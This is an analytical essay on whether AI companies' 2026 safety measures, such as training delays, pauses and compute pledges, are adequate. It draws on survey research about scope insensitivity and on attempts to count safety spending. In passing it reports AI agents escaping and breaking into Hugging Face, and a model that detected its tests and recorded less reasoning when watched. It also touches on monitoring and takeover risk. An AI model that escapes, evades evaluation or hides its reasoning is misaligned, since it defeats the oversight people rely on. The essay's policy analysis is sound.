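AI companies face both kinds of danger. Some failures are accidents, such as a testing partner leaving an internet connection on by mistake, and better checklists should make these rarer roughly in proportion to the effort. Theft of model weights works like the ten doors, and so do escapes by capable agents, because an agent searching for a way out can turn one remaining fault into a breach. OpenAI's agents did this in September, after weeks of work on security. As models become better at hacking, more of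 the danger will probably come from determined searches for faults, and it will matter more whether a company has fixed every one.

Similarly, a delay that looks useless may be valuable, because nobody knows how long safety research needs. If it needs two more years, a six-week delay will leave it unfinished when the dangerous model arrives. But if any length up to five years is equally likely, six weeks would be enough in about 2% of cases (6 weeks out of 260), provided that researchers used the time fully and that dangerous models really did arrive six weeks later. A 2% chance of avoiding a catastrophe is worth a lot, and it is compatible with the critics' claim that the delay is far too short.

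### Partial steps as practice

Defenders of partial steps also argue that people learn from them how to take larger ones. Lifland thinks Anthropic's 14-day waiting period is useful partly as practice, though he would like it to be longer. He expects less from the six-week delay to pretraining. Some people looked only at the six weeks, and Roger Dearnaley replied in a comment under StanislavKrym's post that Anthropic was also taking several other costly steps.

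Grace applies the same idea to a general pause. Some people want to save a pause for the last possible moment, when researchers would have the most advanced AI to help them, or fear that the public will tolerate only a few months of pausing in total. She answers that nobody can stop an industry at a precise moment, and that pausing once would make it much easier to pause again. She thinks many people currently don't support a pause because they believe it is impossible.

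Several commenters doubted that practice works this way in politics. One said that the measures against Covid brought some scientific insight, but that more people seem to judge them badly in retrospect, and he was not sure that countries are even as well prepared for a pandemic as they were in 2020. He thought the benefit of doing something once depends on whether people later judge it effective, fair and worthwhile. Another commenter put the odds at about 50-50 that an early pause would make a later one more likely. He argued that if the pause came when the immediate risk was low, and China caught up during it, opponents could use it as evidence against pausing again.

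The Covid objection is a good one, but it applies less to a pause inside a company, which hardly anyone outside would notice. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September passes the commenter's test fairly well, because the company could point to flaws it had found and fixed. Such a pause can teach a company how to stop its own training runs and what to do with the time, but it gives governments no practice in checking whether a rival has stopped, which Lifland's plan would require.

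A few partial steps may achieve almost nothing. The most likely example is holding back a finished model from customers while continuing to develop the next one. One commenter called such a pause "in many ways worse than useless". Another thought it was roughly neutral, because it slightly weakens the incentive to develop new models but greatly reduces outside scrutiny of what companies use internally. Anthropic held back some newer models in 2026, but it also delayed pretraining, so the objection applies to only part of what it did.

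### The charge of false reassurance

Some critics think an inadequate effort can do harm if a company presents it as caution. People who hear that a company has made a great sacrifice for safety may conclude that the problem is under control and stop pressing for laws or outside checks.

This charge needs its own evidence, because a company can make an inadequate effort and describe it honestly, in which case nobody has reason to relax. To prove harm, a critic has to show that people mistake a large effort for a sufficient one, which experiments could test, and that they then demand less than they otherwise would have.

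The argument is strongest when a company describes the result as well as the effort. Rodriguez reports in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Safety testers had found that Astra could tell it was being tested around half the time, and they told OpenAI that they could not establish whether the model was safe. A customer who read only OpenAI's description would have been more confident than the evidence allowed.

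The charge is weaker against Amodei's November essay. He called six weeks "very substantial", but he also asked for binding laws and wrote that nobody should trust large technology companies' self-regulation as a complete solution. WPXI's Associated Press story reported both the delay and the request for legislation, so even readers of a short news account learned that he did not think voluntary measures were enough.

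Some people doubt that companies mean such requests. In June, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported that the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa did not think this was a genuine call to slow down and said that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". Anthropic later accepted some delay in the race, which is evidence against the strongest version of that view.

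Americans do not seem reassured either. Rodriguez reports that two thirds of them, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. The figure might still have been higher without the companies' announcements. Grace thinks people dislike AI but feel powerless over it. She expects visible restraint to make them demand more, because they would see institutions actually changing its course.

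### Why one company does not stop alone

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

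The signatories asked only that a slowdown be made possible, not that anyone slow down yet. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, added in a personal comment that such an effort works only if it is international and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government became involved.

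Rodriguez, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a career-advice group concerned about AI risk, explains why the competitive pressure may grow. If OpenAI pauses for a month today, its competitors get about a month ahead. If a competitor's AI could do all the work of AI research, thousands of copies working day and night might make several months' progress during the same pause. OpenAI has said in its safety framework since 2025 that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Rodriguez concludes that someone has to set rules for all the companies at once. Her reasoning also suggests that a company willing to slow down alone should do so early, while a month's pause would still put it only about a month behind.

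How much room a company has to slow down depends on how close its less careful rivals are. Commenters on the forum post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* disagreed about how close xAI, Elon Musk's company, is. One doubted that xAI would sell a large part of its computing power to Anthropic if it were near the frontier. Another pointed out that xAI had lost senior staff, especially founders who had worked on pretraining. This evidence is not conclusive, but it suggests that Anthropic has more room than a simple list of competitors would imply. thezvi also thinks the US lead over China is larger than Amodei does. But a weaker xAI and a larger lead over China would not give Anthropic much more room against OpenAI, which is certainly close.

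People at Anthropic also differ about the consequences of falling behind. Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, published a piece in September called "You can't do safety from second place". Shapira lists it among the references for a podcast episode in *AI Has Become Profoundly WEIRD, But Is Anyone Noticing?* Amodei makes a weaker claim in a footnote to his November essay, where he says that a company that is not in the lead can still raise industry standards, just less powerfully. If he is right, Anthropic could give up first place and keep some of its influence.

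Companies also have a financial reason to keep going. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over the next five years, and points out that investors who pay enormous prices for AI companies' shares expect steadily better models. Worry about careless rivals and worry about the share price would each lead a company to behave in much the same way, so outsiders can't easily tell how much each motive counts.

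Even if the concern about rivals is sincere, it helps explain why premise 3 is true and does not refute the critics' argument, because a company held back by competition will do less than the danger requires. Critics who accept the concern should change their remedy, putting more effort into laws and treaties and less into asking Anthropic to stop alone. Lifland's plan already leans in that direction.

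### Whether good choices can make the risk very small

Amodei argues that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how developers build it, unlike the fixed odds of a dice roll. They decide how carefully to train a model, how to test its safeguards and whether to hold it back when something looks wrong, and he believes the right decisions can make the risks very small. He also says that stopping or pausing AI development would be infeasible and undesirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that it is possible to build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

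thezvi complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. He agrees that careless developers can make the risk much worse, but that doesn't show that careful ones can make it small. He also finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover that safe development had become impossible. Nor is the promise to stop easy to rely on, since Anthropic dropped an earlier and more specific commitment to stop in February.

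Amodei expects safety research to be productive now because today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn a great deal from them. In his September essay, he wrote that the models of 2023 were too weak to show the failures that matter, and that trying to study alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good argument for using extra time well, but a much weaker one for thinking that a year or two will be enough, because a subject can be ready for study and still take decades to understand.

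The testing of Astra also makes the reply harder to accept. Astra noticed many of its tests, and according to Rodriguez, it also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that people were reading. Companies rely heavily on watching a model's behavior and reading its reasoning to decide whether it is safe. If both methods are becoming less reliable, a careful company may make the wrong choice without knowing it. Better methods, such as examining a model's inner workings, might fix this. Amodei could therefore still be right, but he is asking people to trust choices that nobody can yet check very well.

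thezvi suggests a question that would make the disagreement clearer: would Amodei want an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined it? If so, his real objection is that China would not stop, and he and Lifland should be able to agree on trying for a treaty. If not, he is relying on the benefits of AI and on his confidence that people can build it safely, and he owes his critics a better defence of that confidence.

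### Whether the danger is overstated

The simplest objection to the critics' argument is that the risk in premise 1 is small, in which case present safety work may be enough, or even excessive. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, comes close to this position. "Human willpower is capable of figuring out how to safely scale these models," he told Mills, adding that open models, which anyone can download and run, were one way to do it. President Trump has repeated that he will not slow AI down. Like others whom Mills describes, he sees a safe future for it.

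Krishnaswamy expresses confidence that people will solve the problem, but he doesn't show that they have solved it. His statement would be true even if companies needed to spend ten times as much on safety. Trump and others also argue that companies will make their products safe to avoid lawsuits or prosecution. Legal liability does give companies a real incentive to prevent ordinary harms. Amodei and thezvi both want to keep it, but neither thinks it is enough on its own, and no court could compensate anyone after a disaster on the scale that most worries the critics.

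Other people who play down the danger don't conclude that companies are doing enough. In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The journalist David Farrier (2026) thought the news coverage was absurdly overheated, and complained in *Please Stop It* that readers could easily think lines of code were coming to life. He still wants people to be wary of AI, for what he considers the right reasons. His complaint is fair about some of the coverage, but none of the four premises requires an AI system to be alive. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, whether or not they were alive.

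Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, is relatively unworried about extinction but still supports a pause. He told Shapira, in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, that he would like to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He mainly fears that a handful of companies will control extremely powerful AI and leave the public enfeebled, and making that AI more obedient to its owners could make this worse. In Casper's view, some of what companies count as safety work adds to the risk he cares about most, so doing more of it would not help.

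Published estimates of the risk vary widely. A list of podcast episodes in Shapira's *“Superintelligence.com” Founder’s Plan To Get P(Doom) Below 0.01%* gives the economist Noah Smith's p(doom), his estimate of the chance that AI destroys humanity or does something comparably bad, as 0.1%. The guest on Shapira's episode, the AI designer Craig Kaplan, puts his at 10%. In *AI #194*, thezvi reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote in November of a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". thezvi agreed that the danger in 2027 was real, but thought that many people had changed their minds too much in response to METR's findings about Anthropic's speed.

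An uneventful 2027 would not settle this. Suppose that one forecaster gives a 20% chance of takeover within the year, that another gives 0.1%, and that an observer starts out thinking each equally likely to be right. After a quiet year the observer should still give the alarmed forecaster about a 44% chance of having been right:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.999) ≈ 0.44

thezvi expects some people to treat a quiet year as proof that the warnings were worthless, and this calculation supports his advice to ignore them. But the alarmed forecaster should lose some credibility, and would lose much more after several quiet years in which AI had continued to improve.

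Even a very low estimate of the risk doesn't show that present effort is enough. Kaplan wants the risk brought below 0.01%, so the companies would still be falling short of that target if the risk were 0.1%, as Smith estimates. Anyone who thinks they already do enough therefore has to defend both a low estimate of the risk and the level of risk they consider acceptable.

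## Experiments on how people judge the size of a response

The charge of false reassurance depends on the assumption that people mistake a large effort for a sufficient one. Economists and psychologists have studied related mistakes for decades, mostly by asking people to put a value on saving wildlife or human lives. None of the studies below involved an AI company, so applying their findings to safety announcements is an inference.

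### A hundred times as many birds

In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska. Exxon expected the authorities to base part of their damages claim on contingent valuation, a method that asks people how much they would pay for something no market sells, such as a clean coast. The company hired researchers to test the method, and *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992) reported the results.

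In one experiment, 1,205 shoppers at two malls near Atlanta read about migrating waterfowl that die when they land in ponds of waste oil. Wire nets over the ponds would prevent the deaths. Each shopper was randomly assigned one of three questionnaires, which differed only in how many birds the nets would save. Researchers asked for the most that the shopper's household would agree to pay for the nets each year through higher prices.

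| Birds saved each year | Stated share of the 8.5 million birds on the route | Mean answer | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1% | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | Less than 1% | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | About 2% | $88 | $25 |

Economists call this scope insensitivity, meaning that people's judgments change little when the size of a problem changes a lot. Households offered an average of 4 cents per bird when the nets would save 2,000 birds, and less than 0.05 cents per bird when the nets would save 200,000. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test.

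Individual answers varied a lot, so the survey can't rule out a modest effect. Based on the standard deviations that Desvousges and colleagues report, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in average answer between the smallest and largest programmes is roughly −$21 to +$37. A hundredfold increase in birds might therefore have raised the true average by almost half, but probably not by much more.

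A less worrying explanation may also account for some of the answers. In early trials of the questionnaire, many people estimated what the programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them, and a net costs the same however many birds would have landed in the pond. The researchers added a sentence to correct this, but some of the shoppers may still have estimated the cost. Others may have based their answers on the percentages, which were small in all three versions.

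Exxon had an obvious interest in the result, because a method that doesn't distinguish between 2,000 birds and 200,000 is a poor basis for assessing damages. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, wrote in a foreword to the 2010 edition that the company had not pressured them.

### What better surveys find

The main reply came from the economist Richard Carson, who had worked on the opposite side from Desvousges in disputes over environmental damage. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, listed more than 30 studies in which separate groups valued different amounts of something and gave significantly different answers. He blamed failures to find a difference on small samples, poor descriptions and settings such as shopping malls, where people don't concentrate. In one case, a pilot survey about toxic chemicals in fish found no difference in how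 people valued a full and a partial information programme. After the researcher made the questionnaire clearer, the difference appeared.

Carson also described a survey about Mono Lake in California, in which people valued two successive rises in the water level highly and a third much less. The third would have toppled many of the lake's famous mineral towers, so these respondents were clearly paying attention to what they would get for their money.

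Two other researchers, Schkade and Payne, repeated the bird survey with 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. They reported that the number of birds had no significant effect on the answers. Carson reanalysed their data using the logarithm of each answer, to reduce the influence of a few enormous ones, and did find an effect. He also found one in the original survey after removing the most extreme answers, though he conceded that the remaining answers did not rise steadily with the number of birds.

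Carson's corrections show that people noticed the number of birds, but the effects he found are small. His equation for the Schkade and Payne data implies that people would pay about twice as much to save 200,000 birds as to save 2,000. The line he fitted to the trimmed answers from Atlanta implies an increase of about a third.

Carson's tests check only whether people will pay more for a larger amount of a good. He points out that economic theory doesn't determine how much more they should pay, and someone who cares about birds may reasonably value the last thousand birds less than the first thousand. This is a good defence of contingent valuation, but it is less helpful for judging whether a safety effort is adequate, which requires getting the magnitude roughly right. A person can easily see that a year's delay is longer than six weeks without knowing whether either is long enough.

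Carson acknowledged some exceptions among the surveys he reviewed, such as early food safety surveys in which people's answers did not seem to respond to the size of the risk. He was unsure whether the cause was short telephone interviews or the difficulty of explaining small changes in risk. These surveys are probably the closest of the group to AI safety, where a measure may lower the yearly chance of a disaster from one small number to another.

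In a survey about preserving horse farms in Kentucky, people valued saving all the farms less than saving 75% of them, probably because they did not believe anyone would save them all. If people treat companies' promises the same way, a very ambitious safety plan could impress them less than a modest one.

### Saving the same number of lives

Psychologists have found that people often judge a rescue by the proportion of victims it saves. In the first of three studies in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1996), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked 54 students to imagine that they were officials choosing between government programmes. Two of the programmes would each provide clean water and save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000.

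The students compared each water programme with a road-building programme and a jobs programme, but never directly with the other water programme. On a scale from −6 to +6, where positive numbers favoured the refugees, the small-camp programme averaged +0.45 and the large-camp programme −0.20. The gap is modest, but both programmes saved the same number of lives, and most students knew this. When the students were later asked directly where it was better to save lives, 44% chose the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% chose the larger one.

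Only one student mentioned the risk of riots, which could be a practical reason not to send a little water to a huge, desperate crowd. Seven mentioned that the people saved might catch cholera again, which could also favor a small camp, but several of them used it as a reason to help the larger one.

In a second study, 162 students rated, on a scale from 0 to 8, the benefit of sending an aircraft carrying a water-purification system that could keep about 1,500 people alive.

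| What varied | Average rating | Share who would send the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Camp of 11,000 | 6.46 | 93% |
| Camp of 250,000 | 4.54 | 59% |
| System certain to work | 5.67 | 78% |
| System with a 60% chance of working | 5.33 | 74% |

These results leave out the 17% of students who wrongly thought that the aircraft would save many more people in a small camp. Lowering the chance of success to 60% cuts the expected number of lives saved from 1,500 to 900, yet it reduced the average rating by only 0.34, while camp size changed the rating by 1.92 despite making no difference to the number of lives saved. If people read safety announcements in the same way, they may pay too little attention to the chance that a measure won't work at all.

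*Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* describes the same pattern, citing Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), Bartels (2006) and the refugee studies.

Paul Slovic, one of the researchers on the refugee studies, has also reported that people rated a safety measure that would save 98% of 150 lives above one that would save 150 lives, even though the first would save three fewer people. This is probably because people can easily see that 98% is close to the best possible result, but have nothing to compare "150 lives" with.

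### Numbers without a comparison

The psychologist Christopher Hsee has studied why some numbers are hard to judge alone. In one of his experiments, people considered two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 10,000 entries that looked new and one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Among people who saw only one dictionary, those shown the new-looking one offered more, but people who saw both offered more for the one with 20,000 entries. Anyone can tell that a torn cover is bad, but few people know how many entries a music dictionary should have.

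The number of security flaws Anthropic fixed, 18,000, is rather like the number of entries in the dictionary, because few readers know what would be normal. A percentage seems easier to judge, but it can also mislead because it leaves out how large or important the whole is.

In the third study by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues, 165 students imagined that they ran a medical charity and said how many lives a treatment must save each year to deserve $10 million. About 65% required a treatment to save more lives if the disease killed more people. Within that group, the median requirement was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year, and 100,000 for one that killed 290,000.

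The same students then saw three treatments together. One would save 10,000 people from a disease that killed 15,000, another would save 15,000 out of 160,000, and the last would save 20,000 out of 290,000. This time most of the students ranked the treatments by the number of lives saved, and only 16% ranked them by proportion. Seeing the treatments side by side removed much but not all of the bias.

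The unit matters as well. Psychologists often describe how large something feels with a power function:

perceived size = *k* × (actual size)^β

Here *k* is a constant, and β measures how quickly the feeling grows. If β is 1, twice as many deaths feel twice as bad. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues cite an experiment on death tolls in wars that put β at 0.32. With that value, a war with nine times as many deaths feels only about twice as large, since 9^0.32 ≈ 2. When the researchers gave the same tolls as deaths per day, β rose to 0.99, and people's judgments became almost proportional to the tolls.

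One possible reason is that people compare a number with others they have come across. Most fatal events kill very few people, and an article from the British Academy argues that this is why people are sensitive to differences between small death tolls but not between large ones. Its model predicts that a medium-sized disaster will shock a country more if that country rarely experiences mass deaths.

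If people judge delays in the same way, their reaction to Anthropic's six-week delay will depend on which other delays they know about. Someone who has followed OpenAI's pauses of two weeks and 11 days will probably think six weeks is long. An engineer used to projects that run years late may hardly notice it.

### Stopping after a single action

Another psychologist, Elke Weber, uses the term "single-action bias" for people's tendency to respond to a threat by doing one thing and then stopping, even when doing several would protect them better. She found that farmers in the American Midwest who worried about global warming tended to change how they farmed, change how they priced their crops, or support government action, but few did more than one of these. She thinks people stop because the first action relieves the worry that prompted it.

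The farmers' behaviour fits that explanation but doesn't prove it. A farmer may be able to afford only one change, or one change may solve most of the problem. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to assign the first action at random and then measure both worry and further action.

The bias doesn't describe OpenAI or Anthropic very well, since both took several measures in 2026 and OpenAI stopped training a second time. It may better describe the people watching them. A legislator alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in might feel less urgency after hearing that OpenAI had paused, without asking what the pause achieved. The legislator would be falsely reassured without misjudging the size of the effort, because they would have stopped thinking about the problem once somebody had acted on it.

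### Errors in both directions

Judging a safety measure by the proportion of a risk it removes can make it look better or worse than it is. Suppose one measure cuts a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster by 98%, and another cuts a 1 in 10 chance of an equally bad disaster by 2%. The first removes 0.098 percentage points of risk and the second removes 0.2, about twice as much. Many people would still prefer the first, because it nearly solves its problem while the second seems to make hardly any difference.

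So a company can impress people too much with a high percentage on a narrow test. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on forbidden hacking requests, for example, doesn't show how much of the total danger comes from requests like those. Critics can mislead people in the opposite direction by comparing a useful measure with an enormous problem. A reader who sees that a six-week delay is only 6% of two years may dismiss it, even if it was well worth making.

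The charity study suggests a partial remedy, which is publishing both the absolute effect and the total, alongside the same figures for the alternatives. An AI company can't measure its effect on risk directly, but it could report how many flaws of each severity its testers found in the latest month as well as how many it has fixed, or how many people work on safety as well as how many have just moved into that work.

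How students judge imaginary refugees may also be a poor guide to how regulators or investors read a company's announcement. Regulators have more time and expert advice, and investors have money at stake. But a regulator's expertise only helps if there are totals to compare the figures with, and companies release few of those totals.

Researchers could test the false-reassurance charge by giving one group Anthropic's original announcement and another group the same announcement with an estimate of how much time safety research needs. They would ask both groups whether the effort is sufficient and whether they want binding laws. If the first group were more likely to call the effort sufficient but wanted laws just as much, people would have misjudged the effort without the harm that critics fear.

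## Counts of safety staff, money, computing power and research

To calculate the share of a company's spending that goes to safety, an outsider needs to know both its safety spending and its total spending. Totals became easier to find in 2026, because Anthropic and two Chinese developers offered stock to the public and had to disclose their accounts. Safety figures still come mostly from passing remarks and promises, the best known of which OpenAI made in 2023.

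### OpenAI's promise of 20%

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, which had four years to find a way of controlling AI much smarter than people. The summary at the top of *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" (compute means computing power). The main text spread that 20% "over the next four years".

The phrase "secured to date" limits the promise to the computing power OpenAI had lined up by July 2023, but people soon left the phrase out. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) quotes a tweet by Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount". A South China Morning Post headline described the project as getting a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

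An invented example shows how much the missing words matter. Suppose that a company has 100 units of computing power and promises 20 of them to safety over four years. The company grows quickly, so that 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 units become available in the four years, or 4,000 in all. The promise then comes to 0.5% of the total:

20 ÷ 4,000 = 0.5%

If the safety team uses five units of computing power a year, its share of the total falls from 5% in the first year to less than 0.2% in the last.

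The wording also allows more generous readings. A unit might be a set of chips the team can reuse every year, or "secured" might include chips the company has ordered but not yet received.

| Reading of the promise | Units for safety | Share of the 4,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the first 100 units, used once | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20% of the first 100 units, available again each year | 80 | 2% |
| 20% of all units on order, if orders cover the first two years | 80 | 2% |
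| 20% of everything over the four years | 800 | 20% |

Most headlines suggested the last reading, which is 40 times as large as the first and the hardest to reconcile with what OpenAI wrote.

Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. That month, Fortune (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work who said OpenAI had never given it the promised computing power and had routinely turned down its requests for more. The sources were unnamed and may have sympathised with the team, but their agreement is fairly strong evidence.

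The announcement leaves OpenAI some room for a defence. The four years had barely begun, and OpenAI had written that it expected many teams to contribute, so other teams' work on the problem could count towards the 20%. But it had called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and described the project as additional to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT, so ordinary product safety work can't make up the shortfall. A team that can't get computing power in its first year is also unlikely to get much done.

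As OpenAI grew, keeping the promise took a smaller share of its computing power. In the invented example, the company could wait until the fourth year and hand over all 20 units at once, which would be less than 1% of that year's computing power. OpenAI may well have spent the amount it literally promised on alignment by now, but that would prove very little.

A team may also not receive the percentage of computing power it was promised if executives must approve its requests. Researchers at OpenAI apply to top executives for computing credits, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). People close to the company told the newspaper that researchers who did not work on language models often had requests refused or got too little to test their ideas.

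### The computing power OpenAI moved in 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman told *TIME* that OpenAI had redirected a significant amount of computing power and many researchers to alignment and monitoring, according to the newsletter The Deep View. The amount may have been significant, but that description doesn't show what share of OpenAI's computing power or researchers went to this work before or after the change.

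Even a percentage is unclear unless the company says what it is a percentage of. Suppose that a company uses half its computing power for research and 2% of the total for safety, then announces that it has moved 5% to safety. If it means 5% of the total, safety now gets 7% of the total. If it means 5% of the computing power used for research, safety gets only 4.5%.

*OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's 20% figure for monitoring as computing power added on top of existing work. The figure happens to match the 2023 promise, but it is a percentage of only the work that OpenAI monitors. If OpenAI monitored everything it did, monitoring would use 20 units of computing power for every 100 units of other work, or about 17% of the total. If half of the other work needed no monitoring, the share would be about 9%.

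The two figures also cover different work. Monitors catch bad behaviour in models that are running now, while the Superalignment team was supposed to discover how to control models that did not exist yet. A company could monitor every model it runs and still do no research on how to control future ones.

Ten current and former OpenAI employees told reporters that the company was taking resources from experimental research to improve ChatGPT. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, replied in February 2026 that "long-term, foundational research" still accounted for the majority of the company's computing power and investment, The Irish Times reported. His reply reveals little about the share devoted to safety, because research into more capable models can also be long-term and foundational.

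### What the accounts leave out

Company accounts are more reliable than interviews. Epoch AI, a research group that collects AI industry data, used published accounts to break down spending at MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026. Anthropic had not yet published accounts, so Epoch AI relied on reports in *The Information*. Anthropic expected a loss of $5.2 billion, before items such as interest and tax, on revenue of $4.5 billion, which implies expenses of $9.7 billion.

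| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |
| Computing power for research and development | 42% | 45% | 59% |
| Computing power for serving customers | 28% | 12% | 3% |
| Staff | 30%, including other costs | 15% | 23% |
| Other | included above | 27% | 15% |

Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on computing power in 2025. It called its Anthropic figures somewhat speculative, but this one is close to the $7.3 billion given in the *Wall Street Journal*'s report on Anthropic's prospectus, as quoted by thezvi.

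None of these accounts lists safety spending separately, and nobody could calculate it from the items they do list. Staff costs include safety researchers' salaries, and research computing includes their experiments. The automated filters that check customers' requests probably fall under the cost of serving customers.

Anthropic's prospectus has newer and firmer numbers, but it also leaves out the share spent on safety. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing power in the first half of 2026. At most 27% went to serving paying customers, and at least 66% went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The filing doesn't explain how Anthropic divides its computing power between these uses. A safety share of either 1% or 30% would fit the published figures.

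The prospectus shows that Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on computing power in the first half of 2025 and 3.8 times as much in the same period a year later. A safety team whose spending on computing power stayed the same would have lost about three quarters of its share. To keep a 1% share, the team would have had to increase its spending from about $23 million to about $90 million.

Staff figures are also incomplete. Anthropic has disclosed its headcount and staff moves, but calculating the share of staff who work on safety would also require knowing how many were already doing so.

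### Counting publications

Outsiders can at least count what companies publish. Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used a Google language model to estimate, from each title, the probability that the work concerned safety, capabilities or something else. Finke classed an item as safety if its safety probability rounded up to one, and fitted a curve to each company's share of safety items over time.

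Safety made up a growing share of OpenAI's posts and a slightly growing share of DeepMind's papers. Surprisingly, Anthropic's share fell steadily. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from around 2023, and that someone looking only at recent output might rank it level with OpenAI.

The data are thin for that conclusion. OpenAI's 59 posts cover ten years, or about six a year, so reclassifying one post can change a typical year's share by 17 percentage points. Titles can also mislead, and a blog post on a company's front page differs from a paper in an index. Finke acknowledged these differences between the companies, and added in a later version that the confidence intervals overlap or nearly do.

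Readers found more serious problems when Finke posted the analysis to a forum. One pointed out that the count had missed a separate alignment blog, the only place where much of Anthropic's safety work appears. Finke agreed and said a new version was needed. Until someone makes one, the decline at Anthropic is weak evidence, because part of it may come from where the company publishes its work.

Another reader objected that DeepMind publishes a lot of scientific research unrelated to its main language models, which makes its safety share look small. The reader also thought that no public data could answer the question, because companies rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable. Finke had expected companies to publish successful results after perhaps six months. The reader replied that they mostly don't, but that many still publish commercially useful safety work.

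If the reader is right, publication counts overstate safety's share of research, possibly by a lot. Imagine a company with 100 research projects, 10 of them on safety. It publishes 8 of the safety projects and 12 of the others, so safety makes up 40% of its publications but only 10% of its research. The next year it becomes more secretive and publishes 8 safety projects but only 4 others. Safety rises to 67% of its publications, although the research hasn't changed. OpenAI's apparent improvement could also come from publishing less of its other research.

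Sorting papers by topic is probably more useful than adding them up. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) did this for companies such as Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. It listed nine papers on safety evaluations, three on making AI honest and two on designing systems to be safe from the start. It found none on multi-agent safety, which concerns the dangers of many AI systems acting together. Two years later, about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined in the attack on Hugging Face. Some companies may have studied the problem without publishing, but an overall share would hide this kind of gap.

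The review also looked at what companies have an incentive to study, so that charities and governments could avoid paying for research that companies will do anyway. If companies mostly choose safety work that also helps them sell products, doubling the budget may not increase research on unprofitable topics.

### What counts as safety work

All these counts depend on separating safety work from other work, but much work is both. OpenAI's 2023 announcement gave reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings guide a model's training, as an example of a technique for aligning AI. The same technique makes a chatbot follow instructions, which is a large part of what customers pay for.

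The Superalignment team's goal was even harder to classify. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher roughly as capable as a person and run it on vast amounts of computing power. A system that could do original alignment research could probably also do research on making models more capable. In February 2026 Chen said, without mentioning alignment, that OpenAI's long-term research was heading "towards an automated researcher". OpenAI could therefore count work on much the same system as safety in one year and as capabilities in another.

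Classifying a project by its purpose lets the people who run it decide whether it counts as safety work, and they have reason to say it does. Classifying it by its effect would be better in principle, though the effect may not be clear for years. A company could also ask whether it would have done the work anyway for commercial reasons. That is a good test of how much the company is giving up for safety, but not of how safe its models are, since a filter that protects the company from lawsuits may also stop an attack.

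The answer also depends on which dangers a person has in mind. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* counted work on making AI systems unlikely to pose large-scale risks of accident or misuse, and treated efforts to make society more resilient as a separate subject. One of Finke's readers thought that no company was doing anything that could prevent human extinction, and that the world would be slightly safer without any safety teams. On that view, every company's safety share is zero, regardless of what it reports spending on safety.

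A company could avoid some of this argument by reporting mixed work separately. Suppose 3% of its research computing power goes to work done only for safety, 12% to work that makes models both safer and more useful, and 85% to everything else. Its safety share is then between 3% and 15%. The range is wide, but readers could see whether each part was growing, and the company would find it harder to improve its figures by renaming projects.

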